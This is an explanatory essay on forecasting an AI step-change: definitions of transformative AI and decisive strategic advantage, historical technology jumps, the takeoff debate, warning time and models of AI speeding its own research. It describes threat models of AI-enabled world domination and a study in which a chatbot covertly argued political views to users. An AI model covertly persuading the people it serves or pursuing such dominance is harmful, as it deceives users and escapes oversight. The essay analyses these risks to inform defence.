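# Whether AI is about to gain a new power to reshape the world, and when suspicion justifies building defences

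## What the question asks, and what an ability to reshape the world is

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work people used to think needed a human mind, such as writing, programming or proving theorems. Its abilities have grown quickly since about 2020, and the people who study it disagree about what comes next. Some expect it to gain a new kind of power to change the world within a few years. Others expect a long series of improvements that firms and governments adopt at their own pace. People also disagree about whether to pay for protection before anyone knows which side is right.

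The question combines two separate ones, a forecast and a decision. The forecast is whether a step-change is near, meaning a rise in a capability or its effects far larger than the earlier trend would have produced in the same time. The decision is what people should do while the forecast is unsettled. It depends partly on facts that research on AI can't establish by itself, such as how bad the harm would be and how much a defence would cost.

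Someone can doubt that a step-change is coming and still favour defences, just as people insure their houses without expecting a fire. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation now named Coefficient Giving, reasoned roughly this way. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Holden Karnofsky (2016) put the probability of what he called transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more, which is compatible with thinking it will probably not happen. He wrote that he had seen no data or arguments that should make anyone confident about the timing. The organisation still planned to make the risks a major priority. Karnofsky added that the cause would probably have stayed among its focus areas even without this forecast, though with a lower rank.

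Confidence in the forecast does not settle the decision either, because someone who thinks the change is close can still want some defences now and hold others back. Dario Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, wrote that very powerful AI could be one or two years away, or considerably further out. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes his stronger, conditional claim that if the exponential trend continues, "which is not certain", AI will beat humans at essentially everything within a few years. Amodei runs Anthropic, which sells the technology he is making predictions about, so his forecast needs support from elsewhere. He regards voluntary precautions by companies as obviously right. He wants government rules to be simple and limited, because rules can backfire and the sceptics may turn out to be correct. He thinks much heavier action should wait for stronger evidence of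 imminent, concrete danger.

### A few terms

A model is a program that gets its behaviour from training. During training, computers adjust billions of internal numbers, called weights, until the model's outputs fit a vast body of examples or score well on practice tasks. Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT models and Google's Gemini are examples. An agent is a model running inside software that lets it pursue a goal over many steps, for instance by browsing the web, writing files, running programs and sending messages. Because the weights are a file, a company with enough chips can run many copies of one model at once.

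Training compute is the amount of calculation used to make a model. Algorithmic progress is improvement in the methods, so that the same compute yields a better model or an equally good model needs less compute. Frontier laboratories are the companies that train the most capable models, with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind in the lead as of December 2026.

Much of the case for expecting further progress rests on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, and on similar measurements. Amodei describes the "scaling laws", which he and his co-founders were among the first to document, as the observation that AI systems get predictably better as developers add compute and training tasks. He limits this to cognitive skills that people can measure. A trend in those skills is weaker evidence about skills that nobody knows how to measure, and weaker still about effects in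 the world.

### World-shaping capability

World-shaping capability is the amount and kind of change AI systems could bring about in the world in a given time with the access they have. It depends heavily on both the time and the access. A model on a sealed computer has a very different world-shaping capability from a model with the same weights that controls a company's servers. A technology that can change little in two years may be able to change nearly everything in sixty.

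People often use other ideas as stand-ins for an ability to reshape the world, most commonly intelligence. In *Superintelligence* (2014), a book that shaped much of the debate, the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the title word for an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. A system could fall far short of that and still change a great deal. Karnofsky's examples include software that speeds up one highly important area of science while remaining limited in others, and software that makes mass surveillance cheap by replacing the people who interpret the data. An intelligent system can also have little effect if nobody connects it to anything or acts on its answers.

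Test scores measure performance under the tester's conditions, which usually remove the obstacles that matter outside the test. Market value is a worse guide because it reflects what investors expect a company to earn. A firm can become very valuable by taking customers from a rival, and a free tool can change daily life without earning its maker anything.

Destructive power is one part of the ability to reshape the world. It deserves separate treatment because destroying something usually takes less capability than building or ruling it. For example, a group might be able to ruin a city's water supply without being able to run the city. The ability to reshape the world also includes creating cures, cheap energy and new forms of government, and advances in these areas could call for different preparations.

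### Three attempts to name the threshold

World-shaping capability comes in degrees, but people who plan for advanced AI often want a line to watch for. Karnofsky drew his by historical comparison. Transformative AI, in his rough definition, is AI that sets off a transition at least as great as the rise of farming or the industrial revolution. Since that leaves much to judgment, he also gave a detailed version, which a system can satisfy in any of these ways:

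- It can do everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing a technology that goes on to drive such a transition.
- It can do the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016, or more than half of world wages, at about the cost of hiring people.
- It is itself the main driver of the transition, as very advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons might be.

The bar is higher than "industrial revolution" may suggest to readers who are used to hearing about a fourth one. Muehlhauser (2019), in *What Open Philanthropy means by “transformative AI”*, charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. They changed much more after the first industrial revolution than around any other event on the chart, including the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution and both world wars. An AI-assisted plague as deadly as the Black Death could therefore fall below the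 bar, which is awkward for anyone planning defences.

*The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) argues that widespread surveillance may irreversibly change authoritarian governments' ability to suppress dissent, but that such effects fall far short of Karnofsky's comparison. To account for such cases, it distinguishes several levels of transformative AI.

The rough definition's other weakness is that it refers to an effect, and large effects take decades to show. Muehlhauser notes that the eventual impact of the industrial revolution may have been essentially guaranteed by 1810, when most of it had yet to happen. If AI follows that pattern, the point that matters for decisions comes long before anyone can confirm that the transition is under way.

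Amodei defines "powerful AI" by its capabilities rather than its effects on the world. It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. It can use every interface available to a person working remotely and carry out tasks lasting hours, days or weeks without supervision. It has no body, but it can direct laboratory equipment and robots through a computer. The resources used to train it can run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, alone or in teams. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", and elsewhere in the essay he asks the reader to imagine 50 million people, all much more capable than any Nobel laureate or statesman.

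This description is useful because observers can check most of it before the consequences arrive. AI has already met one of its conditions, the ability to prove unsolved theorems. But the description leaves out nearly everything about the world the AI would act on. Amodei allows that the physical world, or the software the model deals with, may limit what it can do, but the model qualifies as powerful AI either way. The definition would therefore include a country of geniuses whose owner only lets it answer exam questions, but not a specialised tool, however dangerous.

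Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* describes it as the point where one faction or entity could "take over the world". The advantage is always relative to rivals. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. The same entry suggests that domination may be much harder to achieve than destruction, since it perhaps requires safety from every existing and future attack.

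Bostrom's definition therefore leaves out two large classes of change. If twenty governments get equally powerful AI in the same month, none of them gains a decisive advantage, though life in all twenty countries may become unrecognisable. An attack that wrecks civilisation and the attacker together also leaves nobody dominant. But the definition identifies the danger of an irreversible concentration of power more clearly than the other two do. How a lead in AI would turn into domination is less clear than much policy writing assumes. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* opens a series of posts meant to replace that assumption with concrete pathways and judge how plausible each one is.

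It is possible to cross one of the three lines without crossing the others. If cheap AI workers did most jobs but belonged to many competing owners, the world would have transformative AI, but nobody would have a decisive advantage. A state with one narrow tool that disables every rival's weapons might have that advantage without anything like a country of geniuses. A forecast that "it" is five years away is therefore unclear unless the forecaster says which line they mean.

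### What the capability is made of

The ability of AI systems to reshape the world depends on at least six factors: the range of tasks they can do, the quality of their work, the number of copies, their speed, their permission to act, and how fast the world can take up the results. Permission here means what the systems can reach and do, whether or not anyone has authorised it, so a stolen password widens it just as a contract does.

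A toy calculation shows how the factors combine. Take one kind of task within the systems' range. Let N be the number of copies and s their speed relative to a human worker. Let q be the share of their output that is good enough to use, and p the share of the job they are able to carry through with the access they have. The work they deliver, counted in human workers, is then

W = N × s × q × p.

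The world can absorb at most an amount U of that work in the period, so the change that happens depends on the smaller of W and U.

Suppose a million copies run at ten times human speed, half their output is usable, and nothing restricts them. They do the work of 5 million people. If they can carry through only 1% of the job, because a human must sign off the rest and nobody has hired more humans, the figure drops to 50,000. If laboratories, courts or customers can absorb the work of only 20,000, the figure drops to 20,000, and doubling the speed adds nothing. If p is zero, no number of copies has any effect. These numbers are invented, but in general a low value of one factor can cancel high values of all the others, and raising that factor can let the others take effect.

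The formula oversimplifies in some respects. Quality and copies can substitute for one another where results are easy to check reliably. A system that writes a correct proof once in a thousand attempts is very useful if a computer can discard the other 999, but the same success rate would be worthless in surgery. Copies also cannot replace speed when steps must follow in order, so a million agents must wait as long as one for a cell culture to grow.

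*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) gives a glimpse of one factor in isolation, through four persuasion experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. AI systems were more persuasive than world championship debaters and professional canvassers, even when the humans chose their issues, researched them in advance and stood to win £1,000 bonuses. The experts then used a coaching tool to practise against the AI that had beaten them. They still lost at the AI's normal speed and message length, but could tie it when the researchers limited it to human response speeds and human-length messages. Much of what looked like superior skill came from delivering more information in less time.

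### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic working with the AI model Claude, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns prime numbers, those with no factors except one and themselves. Primes thin out along the number line in a way that is predictable on average, with about x/ln(x) of them below a large number x. The hypothesis implies that the true count differs from a refined version of that estimate by an amount that grows no faster than roughly the square root of x.

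He released it as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. Within a day Lean's users had confirmed the result, which has few rivals as a feat of reasoning. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), dozens of people compiled the code without errors, two independent tools confirmed that it proves the accepted statement of the hypothesis, and several separate proof checkers accepted every step.

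At first, it has almost no effect outside mathematics. In *The Riemann hypothesis and cryptography* (2026), on the cryptography blog Key Material, Sophie Schmieg writes that it means "nothing at all" for the field, despite the popular worry that a theorem about primes must threaten encryption. People who generate encryption keys need to know how many random numbers they should expect to try before finding a prime. They can work that out from the average density of the primes, which mathematicians established in 1896.

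Inside mathematics the consequences are larger. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, points to hundreds of results of the form "if the Riemann hypothesis is true, then...", all of which now hold outright. But mathematicians already believed the hypothesis and had been building on it for a century, so much of the uptake came before the proof. Understanding has also lagged behind verification. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that Alpöge's attempt at a human-readable version ran past 250,000 pages and that Alpöge himself dismissed it as unreadable. Of the factors, quality was superb, but range and uptake kept the effect small.

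Romero draws the opposite conclusion, as his title shows, and he may be right in the long run. Yates compares the proof to learning the structure of the atom before nuclear power existed, in that nobody can list the later uses. But Romero mostly offers evidence about ability. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, asks the more useful question of whether the proof is an early warning of dangerously advanced AI. Even a harmless theorem can bear on the forecast, because whatever produced it may work on other problems. How well it works on them depends partly on whether they have a test as reliable as a proof checker.

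### A pathogen tool and an electric motor

Suppose a hypothetical program could only help its user design a more dangerous pathogen. It couldn't hold a conversation or write a letter, so it would be barely intelligent in the ordinary sense, and it would fall far short of Amodei's threshold. Yet its world-shaping capability may be very high, because a contagious disease spreads without people having to adopt it, as they do most technologies. The number of copies of the program would hardly matter, since one success would be enough.

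Other factors can still cancel the threat, because the user needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill to turn a design into an organism. The tool should therefore be measured by how much more a given group could do with it than without it. The difference may be slight for a state weapons programme but decisive for a small group that has a laboratory and lacks only the design. In the second case, controls on materials and equipment would do more good than any test of how capable the program is.

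Electricity is the reverse case, because its effects were enormous but slow to arrive. Business writers were already often comparing AI to electricity when *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* appeared in 2019. Power stations began selling current to the public in the early 1880s, but electric motors did not drive most of the machinery in American factories until about the 1920s, because owners first had to replace equipment and rearrange buildings. Electricity in 1882 therefore had little world-shaping capability over the next five years, but as much as almost anything in history over the next fifty. A claim that AI will be world-shaping is incomplete unless it specifies a period of time. The period matters enormously for defence, since people can build protections against a slow change while they watch it happen. Whether AI would spread as slowly as electricity is disputed.

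### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

The persuasion results of Hackenburg and colleagues sound alarming for democracy. Their systems also raised nearly three times as much real money for charity as professional canvassers did. If AI can out-argue champions, and a few companies run the chatbots that much of the public uses, then a quiet change to a chatbot's instructions might swing an election.

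Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested that fear under close to ordinary conditions in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot service, recruited registered voters from three American states, and gave them four weeks to get used to it. They then randomly divided 3,160 of these voters into groups. Over the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot covertly argued against each person's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject could come up naturally. The others used an unmodified chatbot, and some of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation on the same subject at the end.

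Support for a hypothetical $1,500 monthly payment moved by 1 percentage point in the covert group, which is too small to distinguish from zero, and by 21 points after the one open conversation. A finer scale built from three questions did show a slight shift in the covert group, of 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 after the open conversation.

The models could clearly persuade, but the covert chatbot had few openings to do so. It raised basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and four in ten people in that group never met the argument, although the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to create more chances. Even among people who received the argument because of the experiment, the estimated shift was only 0.068 standard deviations, and those whose habits gave the chatbot more openings were no more persuaded than the rest. Remarks worked into a conversation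 about something like household budgets were also brief, with a median of 54 words about basic income per covert conversation, against 212 in the open one. Timing may also explain some of the gap between the open and covert effects, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, while the covert mentions were often days or weeks old.

The chatbot also could not simply have pushed harder, because even with its restrained instructions, people in the covert group were slightly more likely to find it biased and slightly less willing to keep using it. Secrecy limited the permission factor, and users' lack of interest in politics limited uptake. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic count in which elections and voting made up only about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026.

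Observers outside the laboratory report the same gap. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) argues that turning persuasive ability into real influence may be harder than the ability itself suggests. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) finds no evidence of superhuman persuasion in real-world use. Since campaigns and intelligence agencies all have access to the technology, this lack of evidence is some reason to doubt that such persuasion is happening.

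The experiment does not set an upper limit on how persuasive chatbots can be, however. Velez and colleagues changed only the chatbot's standing instructions, and models trained specifically to persuade might do better. But they also chose a subject on which opinions are unusually easy to move. They note that effects as small as theirs could matter in a close election. The effect was small mostly because of the users and the setting, and those can change without any advance in AI. If voters began asking chatbots whom to vote for, the open conversation that moved opinion by 21 points in the laboratory would happen in ordinary life, and the same models would have far more influence than they had the year before.

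## How a step-change differs from fast steady growth

A rise is a step-change only if it departs from the earlier trend, so even a very fast rise is not one if progress was about as fast the year before.

### Measuring a jump in years

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) measures how far a jump in technology departs from steady growth. It divides the size of the jump by the earlier yearly rate of progress, then subtracts the number of years that actually passed. In its example, a technology that had been gaining 2 units a year goes from 600 to 800 units in five years because of a new development. The gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate, so the technology has arrived 95 years early. The investigation calls a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and anything longer large.

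Where progress has been exponential, multiplying by a roughly constant factor each year, the same calculation works with doublings in place of units. If the earlier trend was steep, as it may be in AI, a jump equal to only a few years of progress can still be a large change. Suppose a capability has been doubling every six months and then suddenly rises sixteenfold. That is four doublings, or two years of progress, which falls well short of a moderate jump on the group's scale but could still matter a great deal.

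AI Impacts applied the measure to 38 historical trends. Twenty of them contained at least one jump of ten years or more, and 15 contained one of at least a century. Many of the records were patchy, so the researchers also judged whether each jump clearly broke with what came before. Ten events with jumps of at least a century passed that test. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) lists them: an Egyptian pyramid, a gigantic steamship, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, the George Washington Bridge, nuclear weapons, the gun that shelled Paris in the First World War, the intercontinental missile and a superconductor that worked at an unusually high temperature.

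The researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so the frequencies they found are more like an upper limit than an estimate for technology in general. About a third of the trends had a large, clear jump somewhere. In any given year, the rate was about one per thousand trends. An innovation's fame did not reliably predict a jump. Penicillin, for example, did not produce even a ten-year jump in American syphilis deaths. The two AI trends were the rating of the best chess program from 1984 to 2018 and the error rate in an image-recognition contest won by AlexNet, an influential neural network. Neither contained a ten-year jump, but the contest is weak evidence because it had only two years of earlier results.

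Whether a jump counts as a step-change also depends on the curve that researchers draw through the earlier points. The steamship *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any ship before it. Measured against a linear or exponential trend in ship size, it came about 400 years early. But naval ships had been growing at an accelerating rate, and on a curve that allows for this, it came only 11 or 13 years early.

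Some jumps are the start of faster growth. Fifteen of the 38 trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, someone who has just seen a jump should expect fast progress to continue.

Nuclear weapons are the most dramatic case. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from roughly half as powerful as TNT, by weight, to roughly twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons, in 1945, were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. The earlier progress amounted to two doublings, or one every 500 years. Going from 2 to 4,500 times the power of TNT takes about 11 more doublings, so nuclear weapons brought roughly 5,500 years of progress at once, measured at the earlier rate. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* uses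 fuller data and estimates about 7,000 years.

Atomic bombs may not have brought a sudden jump in cost-effectiveness. In 2014 dollars, an early atomic bomb delivered the energy of a ton of TNT for about $16,800, excluding research costs, while a ton of TNT itself cost about $10,400. *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* estimates that by 1950, when the stockpile exceeded 100 weapons, atomic bombing cost about a tenth as much as firebombing per person killed. Atomic bombs therefore brought thousands of years' worth of earlier progress at once in one quantity, but cost-effectiveness improved rapidly over several years. A forecast of a step-change in AI also needs to specify which quantity is expected to jump.

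### The dispute over takeoff

People who study advanced AI use "takeoff" to mean AI's shift from having a small influence on the world to having an overwhelming one. In 2018 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed a test of its speed. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles within a four-year period that ends before the first one-year doubling begins, and fast otherwise. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* applies this test to history.

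Even "slow" growth is fast here, since doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, whereas an economy growing at 3% takes about 23 years to double. Christiano reasons that somewhat weaker AI will come before incredibly powerful AI and will already be transforming the economy when the more powerful kind arrives. He expects the gap between them to last years.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, expects one project or system to pull far ahead suddenly, while world output stays close to its usual path almost until the end. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* traces the argument to his 2008 debate with Robin Hanson, who thought AI would spread gradually as the industrial revolution had, with many people's inventions building on one another. Yudkowsky thinks a system with 95% of the necessary technology may have less than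 10% of the effect, because it may be too weak to get past the regulations and habits that keep it out of the economy. Its successor may be strong enough to ignore them.

Neither side considers the question settled. Christiano has given about a 30% chance to a fast takeoff by his own test, and 10 to 20% to the more extreme course that Yudkowsky describes. A fast takeoff may also have historical precedents. AI Impacts found two apparent cases in which world output doubled without first having doubled over a period at most four times as long. Both fall between 10,000 and 3,000 BC, around and after the beginning of farming, but the estimates for those millennia are very rough. The industrial revolution was slow by Christiano's test.

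A smooth curve for AI can land on either side of the test. *a slow takeoff might still look fast* imagines that AI can substitute perfectly for people, so that total output is simply human output plus AI output. Let human output stay at 100 while AI output triples every year:

| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth in the past year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 101.2 | – |
| 1 | 3.7 | 103.7 | 2% |
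| 2 | 11.1 | 111.1 | 7% |
| 3 | 33.3 | 133.3 | 20% |
| 4 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| 5 | 300 | 400 | 100% |

The first one-year doubling begins in year 4. Total output has almost doubled over the preceding four years, and a little ordinary growth in human output would complete the doubling, so this counts as a slow takeoff. An economist would still have seen nothing unusual in year 1. If AI output grew fivefold each year instead, total output would have risen by only a third before the one-year doubling began, and the takeoff would count as fast, even though AI improves by a constant factor in both cases.

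World output is also a poor measure of some dangers. The hypothetical pathogen tool, for example, would add almost nothing to output before an attack. Christiano's test is useful only for asking whether an obvious economic signal would come first.

### Chimpanzees and humans

One argument for an abrupt rise compares human and chimpanzee brains. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that the two have the same main parts. The human brain is three or four times larger, with some different wiring and a more developed prefrontal cortex, but it has no extra module for engineering. Our ancestors' brains reached that size in small steps, yet only humans went to the moon. If modest changes to a brain can matter that much, modest changes to an AI system might too. AI systems also grow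 faster than brains ever did. GPT-2 had about 1.5 billion weights, while an unofficial estimate for GPT-4, released four years later, is 1.8 trillion.

Christiano replies, in a passage quoted in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for technology, science or the accumulation of culture, because their survival depends mostly on other things. Simple changes that would have made chimpanzees much better at these skills could therefore go unused for a very long time, and progress could be sudden once the skills began to matter for survival. AI developers, by contrast, try to make their systems useful at every stage, so they should make the easy improvements as they go, leaving few that could combine into a sudden jump.

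The disagreement depends mainly on whether developers are that thorough. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* assigns only a 30% probability to the claim that people will continually pursue every simple, powerful improvement to AI. Researchers have neglected good ideas before, as when the field turned away from neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised them in *Perceptrons*. Developers also train systems on tasks they can measure and hope that the skills carry over to other tasks. An important ability may therefore appear as a by-product of training for something else, and to that extent developers resemble evolution more than Christiano's reply allows.

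His reply weakens the biological argument but doesn't refute it. One case is enough to show that small changes in a mind can have huge effects, but it can't show where AI stands relative to any such threshold, and If Anyone Builds It concedes that nobody knows. AI systems learned from human writing about science and industry from the start, so whatever held back early humans may never have held back AI.

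### How smooth inputs give abrupt effects

Abruptness does not require anything special about brains. It can come out of ordinary arithmetic, as it does when AI takes over the last few tasks in a project. Suppose AI does a share f of the work instantly while people do the rest at their old pace. The project then needs only 1 − f of its former time, so the speed-up is at most

1/(1 − f).

Automating half the work doubles the speed. Automating 90% raises it to 10 times the original, and automating 99% raises it to 100 times. Going from 90% to 99% therefore multiplies the speed by ten, as much as going from zero to 90% did. Anyone tracking only the share of work automated would think progress was levelling off just as its effect on speed became very large.

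Computer engineers call the general form of this Amdahl's law, and they usually cite it against optimists, because a small part that is hard to automate limits the overall speed-up. The last 1% might be the hardest part of the work, or it might be waiting for an experiment that software can't shorten. AI's own speed is another limit. If AI does its share at ten times human speed, automating 99% of the work makes the whole job about 9 times faster, and automating all of it makes it 10 times faster.

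Processes that feed on themselves have a sharper threshold. Suppose each event triggers k others on average, each of those triggers k more, and so on. One initial event then leads to a total of

1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1/(1 − k)

events, as long as k is below 1. The total is 2 when k is 0.5, 10 when k is 0.9 and 100 when k is 0.99. Once k reaches 1 it has no limit.

Reactor operators use this formula for neutrons. In an example from *Subcritical Multiplication Factor*, a shut-down reactor receives 100 neutrons per generation from an outside source, and with k at 0.6 the population settles at 250. *Subcritical Multiplication* (1993), from a US Department of Energy training handbook, works out a case much closer to the threshold. With k at 0.986, a source of 110,000 neutrons a second sustains a production rate of 7.86 million a second. The only change in each neutron's behaviour as k passes 1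 is that it sets off slightly more fission than before.

Crossing the threshold is more dangerous the further past it the process goes. According to *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, from If Anyone Builds It, the physicist Enrico Fermi ran his reactor at a k of 1.0006. At that value the neutron population takes about 1,150 generations to double, compared with about 35 at a k of 1.02. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1* argues that Chicago would have an exclusion zone today if some unforeseen effect had pushed k to 1.02 before anyone could drop in the emergency cadmium. AI development would follow the same formula if each improvement led to k further improvements of the same size, but no instrument can measure k for AI.

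*AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (Grace, 2015) distinguishes the chain reaction inside one pile of uranium from the historical jump in explosive power. Older explosives also relied on chain reactions. The jump came because atomic nuclei hold far more energy than chemical bonds, and Grace sees no obvious counterpart to that in AI. The 7,000 years are therefore not evidence that self-improving AI would advance abruptly.

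Prices can create a threshold as well. Suppose a worker costs $40 an hour and an AI system that can do the whole job costs $80 an hour, with the AI's price falling by a third each year. After one year the AI costs about $53, so the employer still prefers the worker. After two years it costs about $36, which makes it the cheaper choice for every job with those costs. The price fell by the same proportion each year, but the employer had no reason to switch until the second fall.

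Transatlantic flight followed the same pattern, except that the limit was range rather than price. In 1903 the Wright brothers' aircraft could reach about 30 miles an hour, close to the record average speed of ocean liners a few years later, but early planes could fly only hundreds of feet. Aircraft got faster for 16 years without changing the record for crossing the Atlantic. When a plane finally crossed in 1919, Grace notes, it averaged about four times the speed of the fastest liner.

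The price threshold is less sharp in practice, because jobs and wages vary. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* also points out that people can do the parts of a job that an AI system does badly, so a system can be valuable long before it can do the whole job alone. This favours Christiano's picture wherever people stay involved. It is less reassuring about uses in which the last task left to people is the only thing holding back the rest.

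### Claude Mythos

Steady progress can also look like a step-change to outsiders. If a company's models improve a little every month but it releases only one a year, the public sees a large jump each year. The argument over Claude Mythos, a model from Anthropic, depends on this difference between actual progress and what the public sees.

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) argues that Anthropic's unreleased models rule out the view that Mythos was a single jump and the rate of progress has otherwise stayed the same. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that improves AI.) He grants that the public models alone are consistent with that view. Including the latest of the unreleased models raises the estimated pace from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times the earlier one, close to the doubling that the evaluation group METR estimated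 after examining Anthropic's internal data.

A single jump and a faster trend are hard to tell apart at first. Suppose a capability score has been rising by 10 points a year and stands at 110. Half a year later a new model scores 125, where the trend predicted 115. This could be one jump on an unchanged trend, or the pace could have doubled to 20 points a year, with the new model slightly above the new trend line. In both cases the best model will score 130 after another half-year. The scores will differ half a year after that, at 135 if it was a jump and 140 if the pace doubled. A company that tests models before releasing them will know the answer sooner than the public.

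Continuing acceleration is a better-supported reading of Mythos than the reassuring reading, which depends on leaving out the newest models. The size of the acceleration is much less certain, with METR's range running from about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace. Any such comparison also has to include the same kinds of models in both periods. Adding unreleased models only to the recent period would make recent progress look faster, because a company has those models before their public release dates.

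After a single jump, a planner can make every forecast date earlier once and keep using the old rate, but if growth is accelerating, dates forecast that way will keep turning out too late. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, recommend monitoring that can detect discontinuities as well as extend trends, and they warn that yearly assessments would be too slow if transformative capabilities emerged in the late 2020s. They think the laboratories are best placed to track how much AI research is done by AI, and that outsiders' inferences from indirect signs would be far less reliable.

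### Warning time

For defence, whether a dangerous capability arrives in a jump or through fast steady growth matters less than the warning time, the interval between its first clear sign and its arrival at full strength. A big jump can come with plenty of warning. The first intercontinental missile, in 1957, cut the time for sending a weapon from Moscow to New York from about 14 hours to 24 minutes. Grace argues that people could plausibly have predicted this, because rocket speeds were rising faster than aircraft speeds and a rocket must reach a certain speed to fly that far. Physicists discovered nuclear fission in 1938, less than seven years before the first nuclear explosion. Those who understood the discovery had several years' warning of the largest jump in the history of explosives, but wartime secrecy left the public with none.

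Continuous growth can give little warning. *If Anyone Builds It* gives the example of bacteria that double every hour in a dish. The colony takes a day or two to become visible, then covers the dish within hours. The same arithmetic applies to any capability that grows exponentially. If people notice it at 1% of its dangerous level, about 6.6 doublings remain. That takes more than six years if the capability doubles every year, but only 20 months if it doubles every three months. At the faster rate, noticing it at 10% of the dangerous level leaves 10 months. None of these curves contains a step, and doubling the pace of progress would halve each interval.

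*Can we adopt a wait-and-see approach?*, from Yudkowsky and Soares's If Anyone Builds It, rejects waiting altogether because AI could begin to automate AI research quietly inside a laboratory, with no earlier accident to alert anyone. That could happen, and outsiders would then have no warning. But not knowing where a threshold lies is no evidence that it is close. The uncertainty means that the warning time could be longer or shorter than expected, and a short one would threaten any defence that takes years to build.

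## The argument that AI will speed up its own development

Warning time is more likely to be short if AI starts to do the work of improving AI. The British mathematician I. J. Good set out the idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that far surpasses every human being in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, which could then do the same. Good called the result an intelligence explosion.

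*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that Good's idea needs only a feedback process, in which each round of improvements adds to the capacity to make more. A whole laboratory can run such a process, with people, AI agents, automated tests and computers each doing a part. The process need not be a program rewriting its own code, although people often picture it that way.

Good's version starts with a machine that beats everyone at everything. The modern version starts much lower, with AI that does a large part of a laboratory's everyday work. It has four premises:

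- AI can do the work that AI researchers do.
- A shortage of that work is holding progress back.
- Improvements do not become harder to find faster than AI adds labour to look for them.
- The loop runs long enough to make a large difference.

Any of these can be false while the others are true. For instance, a laboratory might automate all its programming but gain little because it has too few chips.

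### A model of the loop

A standard kind of equation from the economics of research makes the argument precise. Let A be the quality of a laboratory's software, meaning how much capability the laboratory gets from a given amount of training compute. Let L be research labour and K the compute available for experiments. Then

growth rate of A = c × Lᵃ × K¹⁻ᵃ × A⁻ᵇ,

where c is a constant.

The exponent a, which lies between 0 and 1, measures how much progress depends on labour as opposed to compute. If a is 0.5, doubling the labour on the same compute raises the pace by about 41%, and quadrupling it doubles the pace. If a is close to 0, adding labour without compute barely raises the pace. The exponent b measures how much harder improvement gets as the software gets better, with 0 meaning that it gets no harder. If b is 0.5, doubling A cuts the pace by about 29% unless the laboratory adds labour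 or compute.

As long as people do the research, L depends on hiring, so there is no loop. Suppose instead that AI supplies the labour, that K is fixed, and that L grows in proportion to A because better software gives the laboratory more or better AI workers on the same chips. The growth rate of A is then proportional to Aᵃ⁻ᵇ. If a is larger than b, growth gets faster as the software improves. If a is smaller, growth slows down even though AI does all the work.

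Suppose a is 0.55 and the first doubling of A takes a year:

| | b = 0.3 | b = 0.55 | b = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Fifth doubling | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| Ninth doubling | 3 months | 12 months | 48 months |

In the left-hand column, the doublings shorten so quickly that A becomes infinite after a little over six years. No real software can do that, so the equation must stop holding before then. The three columns start out the same, so it is hard to know during the first doubling which one applies.

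The assumption that labour grows in proportion to A is only a convenience. If labour grows as A to the power m, growth accelerates when m × a exceeds b, so a modest gain in software could start an explosion if it greatly increased useful labour. Holding K fixed may also be too pessimistic. Better software can let the same chips run more experiments, and if effective K also grew in proportion to A, with m at 1, growth would accelerate for any b below 1. That helps only with experiments that researchers can run on small models with little compute.

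### Which parts of the work AI can do

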